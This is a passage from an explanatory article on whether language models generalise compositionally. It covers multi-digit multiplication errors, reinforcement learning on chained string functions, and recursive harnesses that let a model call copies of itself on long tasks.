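2. Split 63 into the digit 3 and the carry 6.
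3. Add the carry to 28 to get 34.
4. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

The graph shows how much there is to combine. Two three-digit numbers require nine one-digit products, and two eight-digit numbers require 64.

Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. They also trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it to write out every step.

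At most depths of the graph, more errors in the models' written steps came from using an earlier wrong value than from a mistake in the step itself. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came after working that contained at least one error, so the model can't have derived those answers from the steps it wrote.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of the graph that had appeared in training. Problems the models answered correctly contained more of these pieces. The models also used shortcuts, such as the fact that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, the product of 123 and 457 must end in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21.

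By 2026, models could multiply longer numbers before failing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits and all the models failed at 15. Addition is easier because it needs far fewer steps, but models still make mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, and most made a noticeable number of errors with 20-digit numbers. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually computed the sum with a short Python script. At least 55.6% of each model's mistakes involved carrying or misaligned digits.

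Small models still do no better than GPT-4 did. *Close enough?* (October 2026) tested small open models on multiplying two three-digit numbers and found that they were right 26.5% of the time. When they got the hundreds digit wrong, it was still correctly odd or even in 91% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Like the last-digit shortcut, this suggests that the models know part of the answer but lack a complete procedure for reaching it.

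Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, regards such errors as a basic weakness in how models handle numbers, though many of the survey's examples come from older models. Ni also reports that design changes that help when a network is trained from scratch often can't be applied to an existing model. Further training on varied examples and outside help during use work more consistently.

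Multiplying numbers of any length requires only a combination of one-digit multiplication, addition and carrying. A model that multiplies three-digit numbers correctly but fails on 15-digit ones when working without tools therefore hasn't generalised compositionally on its own. The same model may succeed with a Python interpreter, because the interpreter combines the steps for it.

### Rewarding the whole procedure

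GPT-3 learned multiplication by imitating correct answers and worked steps. Many current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model to combine procedures or only makes it more consistent at what it could already do.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can combine functions it has learned. They gave 25 string functions meaningless names such as "func_16" and taught them to the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another appends the string's mirror image. On "tihess", removing and then mirroring gives "tihessehit", while mirroring and then removing gives "tihesehit".

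In the first stage, the model learned each function separately. In the second, it saw only the names and practised with some of the functions, leaving the rest for the test. It could always reason in writing. The researchers compared three kinds of practice:

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
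| Rewards for pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training the model with rewards on single functions raised its accuracy on them to about 90%, but it could hardly combine them. Training on pairs also helped with longer chains, raising accuracy to about 15% on chains of four functions, with smaller gains on chains of five. The tests included chains of up to eight functions.

The gains were still modest. If errors on each function were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply about 80% per function and 51% on three functions, almost twice the actual score. Some functions lengthen the string, so later steps may receive harder inputs than the model was trained on.

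Rewarded practice on pairs of functions also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. On three-function problems, models without this practice mostly ignored some of the functions or misread how they were nested. The model with it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from carrying out a single function wrongly. Its skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had practised combining functions only on strings. The string practice didn't help a model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown.

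Other experiments have given conflicting results on how much reinforcement learning can do by itself. In *OMEGA* (2025), it produced strong results on separate mathematical skills, but models nearly always failed when a problem required two of them. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded models for combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning did reward models for solving chains of three to five problems, but it helped only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

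A likely explanation is that rewards can only strengthen successes that occur. Yuan and colleagues let the model try each problem 16 times and discarded problems on which every attempt failed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the 16 will succeed on about 81% of problems. If the chance is 0.1%, the figure is only 1.6%. Before the second stage, their model could often solve a two-function problem given enough attempts, so there were successes to strengthen. The results would not conflict if the model in *Select and Improve* almost never finished a chain unaided.

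*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% when reinforcement learning was used without a warm-up. A warm-up on worked examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), a controlled study, suggests that rewards can do more than improve familiar behaviour. Its model learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After practice with rewards, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts.

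In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on single operations helps models with sequences of operations, and whether practice on sequences helps with single operations. Their tasks use data structures such as lists and search trees. A single operation might be "insert 4 at position 2" in the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might continue with "delete position 0", which gives [2, 4, 3], and "insert 5 at position 1", which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Practice on single operations barely helped with sequences, while practice on sequences improved single operations or at least did not harm them. The gap was widest on tasks that required merging the results of separate branches. On these tasks the models were nearly perfect on single steps, but as the whole task grew, the accuracy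 of models that had practised only single steps soon fell to almost zero.

He and colleagues give two reasons why practising single steps may not prepare a model to carry out a sequence. Errors accumulate over the sequence, and the sequence produces intermediate states that single-step practice never covers. Single-step practice also never shows the model how to join the steps, although a language model has already read many sequences of instructions, so it isn't learning this from scratch.

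Models trained on some combinations can extend them to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three, this training raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 40% to 69%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 70% to 80%. Performance also depends on the shape of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models playing Countdown learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones, and remained weak on those that nest to the right, like a − (b − (c − d)).

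### Letting a program carry the results

A harness is the program around a language model that decides what text each call receives. Many coding assistants give the model the whole history of the job, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of every command. This history eventually becomes unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model can then perform worse even if each remaining step is easy.

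Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied the recursive language model, a harness that avoids this. It keeps the long input in a variable inside a programming session. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls other copies of the model on them.

To count how many of 10,000 short questions ask about a place, a language model can write a loop that has copies of the model label 50 questions at a time and then adds up the labels. For 80,000 questions, the loop makes eight times as many calls, but each copy still receives 50 questions. Zhang and colleagues describe such a job as locally in-distribution, meaning that each call receives the kind of input the model already handles well, even though the job as a whole is new.

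Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with rewards on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often improved on the short tasks but struggled on the long ones. With a recursive harness, which let it write code and call copies of itself, its results on long tasks improved in step with its results on short ones. A simpler harness that only let the model write code also did well when code alone could solve the task, such as following links through a graph. It did worse on tasks like sorting questions by topic, which require reading each question.

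The recursive harness also transferred best between subjects in all three comparisons. In one, the model trained on finding texts with a similar writing style and then looked for similar mathematics problems. In another, it trained on finding opinions in tweets and then looked for errors in language model transcripts. The programs it wrote for the new tasks closely resembled successful ones from training. On the sorting task, where correct labels were available, the copies were about as accurate on the new tasks as on the old.

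When an engineer writes the program, as in the Tesla example, the engineer supplies the composition, not the model. In a recursive language model, the main model chooses the steps and writes the code, and the programming session carries out the steps exactly in order, passing each result on unchanged. In the terms used earlier, the code serves as the parse, and running it works like a functor. Errors can still come from a badly chosen program or a wrong answer from a copy of the model.

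The harness doesn't supply the skill of writing the right program. On eight harder sets of tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 22.6 out of 100 without a harness and 15.3 with the recursive one. The recursive harness raised a stronger 27-billion-parameter model's average from 30.5 to 46.1. Practice on the six short tasks added 7.0 points to the weaker model's score and 2.4 to the stronger one's. The harder tasks needed different programs from the short ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that what a harness learns through rewards doesn't always compose.

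To teach the 27-billion-parameter model to write suitable programs, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples of each harder task and construct simpler practice tasks that the same kind of program would solve. Training on solutions to these raised the model's score from 46.1 to 58.5. It used copies of itself in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%. This shows that a model can learn to write such programs by practising on simpler tasks, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation because Claude designed the practice tasks for each test.

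The most direct test of combination linked four tasks in a chain, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. The researchers drew the tasks from 87 that the improved model solved 97.5% of the time. If success on each task were independent, the model should complete about 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the chains, though this estimate is probably somewhat high because the researchers chose tasks the model had already solved. The model completed 55.2%, usually working through all four tasks in one growing history. Advising it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original model's completion rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, since that model hadn't yet learned the individual tasks well.

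Zhang and Khattab first made their case in a July 2026 post, titled "Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers" according to shashikant86's blog post *RLM Code*. The "can be" in their November paper is more cautious. In August, Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, tested for a possible side effect, in which a model applies a learned strategy to a task that needs a different one. The trained model never did this more often than the untrained one, and the one result that suggested harm varied in size with the random seed. Hurley also mentions that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the positive transfer with a much smaller model.

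### Software projects and theorems

Models now finish software projects that would take an engineer days, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Both require many steps that build on one another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models solve superhuman tasks, but describe them as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

These achievements overturn the advice that Dziri and colleagues gave in 2023, which was to use Transformers for tasks with only a few steps or where approximate answers are good enough. Their argument was that errors accumulate, and their proof assumes that a model seldom recovers from one. Let ε be the probability that a correct chain goes wrong at any step, and c the probability that a wrong chain gets back on track. Over a long chain, the probability of being right settles at

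c / (c + ε).

If ε is 1% and c is 0.1%, this is about 9%. If c is 50%, it is 98%. A model can use the messages from software tests and proof checkers to find and correct its mistakes. This raises c, so a model that makes mistakes in individual steps can still complete a long project.

Models have also proved theorems that no one had proved before, so they can do more than reproduce solutions they have seen. The steps of such a proof may all be familiar, but combining familiar steps correctly in a new way is compositional generalisation.

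A search with a checker can succeed even when the model is unreliable, because it needs only one correct attempt. If a single attempt at a proof succeeds 4% of the time, at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%, and the checker identifies it. A proved theorem therefore can't show that a model gets *every* combination in the closure right. One wrong sum of two 20-digit numbers is enough to show that the model, working unaided, gets some combinations wrong.

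Coding agents and theorem provers write out their steps and use outside programs, so their achievements don't show what a model can do when it answers without writing out its steps. A model could prove a hard theorem and still be unable to chain four facts in such an answer.

The evidence that practising the parts of a task doesn't teach a model to combine them comes mainly from models of about four to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest ones. The strongest models might learn to combine the parts from fewer examples, or might already have seen enough examples. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in their recursive harness, but only as a reference for the smaller models they trained.
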